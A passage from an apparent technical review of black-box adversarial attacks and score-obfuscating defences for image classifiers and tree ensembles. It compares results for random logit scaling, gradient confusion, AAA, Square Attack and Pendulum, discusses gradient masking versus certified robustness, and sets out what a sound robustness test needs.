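| BruSLe | 79.8% | 51.8% | 38.6% |

Gradient confusion did better in five of the six tests, again with no loss of accuracy. It adds about 15% to prediction time and distorts the scores more. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, which means that 29 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others. The total for random logit scaling was 0.33. Gradient confusion's average exceeds the limit of 0.5, probably because the method rescales the probabilities after the search.

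The measured gradients were less misleading than the method is designed to make them. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the true and returned gradients stayed around 25° to 28°. Following the returned gradient makes the attack worse only when the angle exceeds 90°. At 28°, about one in six small random steps would give the wrong answer about whether the loss fell. That error rate seems too low to explain the whole drop in success, so the defence may also distort the larger changes that Square Attack makes.

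The tests with adaptive attacks don't show how well gradient confusion resists an attacker who has studied it. On an ImageNet vision transformer, ordinary Square Attack succeeded against this defence 33.8% of the time. Two attacks meant to improve on it did worse. A version that averaged ten responses succeeded 24.0% of the time, and Pendulum, which changes direction when progress stalls, succeeded 30.1% of the time. Averaging wasted queries because the responses were identical, and Dashtbani and colleagues designed Pendulum for a different defence, AAA.

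The AAA defence reshapes a model's scores so that attacks get stuck at false minimums. On CIFAR-10, it held the ordinary Square Attack to a 45.8% success rate, but Pendulum, an attack designed with AAA in mind, reached 81.4%.

Neither defence has results on tree ensembles. Random logit scaling would be easy to add to a boosted ensemble, which already computes a total score for each class. Gradient confusion needs the model's derivatives, so it would not work on trees without a smooth substitute.

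### Robustness and obstructed gradients

A model is robust at an input if no permitted change to that input makes it err. With gradient masking, such changes exist but are hard to find by following gradients. Either robustness or gradient masking can produce a low attack success rate in a test.

Random logit scaling and gradient confusion obstruct the search for adversarial examples without making the model more robust. The defended model returns the same label as the original for every input, so it has the same adversarial examples, and a label-only attack would make the same progress against it. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that label-only attacks need far more queries. DPAttack's results no longer support that argument for untargeted attacks.

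A certified defence provides evidence of a different kind. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models*, put a trained denoiser in front of an image classifier that they could only query. The combined system adds random noise to many copies of an input, cleans each copy and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change below a certain L2 norm can alter the result. On CIFAR-10, the method certified correct answers for 54.87% of images against changes with an L2 norm below 0.25, compared with 19.16% for a simpler version. The guarantee applies to every attack within that limit, however many queries it makes. (The researchers used zeroth-order optimisation to train the denoiser, because they could not backpropagate through the classifier.)

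Resistance to ZOO alone does not guarantee that a deployed model is protected. Rounding or a flat region can make ZOO's estimated slopes zero even when an adversarial example is close by. On the phishing data, ZOO appeared to have almost no effect on XGBoost, but Square Attack fooled it easily. Rajhans and Khawarev therefore recommend using Square Attack as the main black-box test for tree ensembles and reporting the strongest available attack as the headline result.

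### What a sound test needs

A defender testing a model's robustness should try attacks that fail for different reasons. Gradient estimation, random search, label-only search and transfer cover the main black-box approaches. The defender can also use methods that require access to the model. For trees, exact search or Veritas can find adversarial examples that query-based attacks miss, or prove that none exist within the perturbation limit. If the model has a special defence, the defender should design at least one attack specifically against it.

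The attacks should start from the same inputs, with the same perturbation limit and maximum number of queries. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that their budgets did not match. They also let each feature change independently, which can produce impossible network records, such as packet and byte counts that contradict each other. A test of a working detector should count only changes that a real attacker could make.

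Success rates and query counts have to be reported together. In the CIFAR-10 test with the L-infinity limit, gradient confusion reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, and the mean number of queries per successful attack fell from 112 to 11. The lower mean doesn't show that the attack became more efficient, because most of the harder images had dropped out of the average. A curve of success rate against queries, with failures included, avoids this problem. Timings also have to be reported with the batch size, the hardware and the time per query.

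To test the deterrence claim, researchers would attack forests of several sizes with ZOO and faster methods, using an efficient program, before and after retraining. They would record how long an attacker waits for the first success and how long the detector takes to check an ordinary frame. Extra trees would be a useful deterrent if the attacker's waiting time grew much faster than the detector's checking time under every attack tried.
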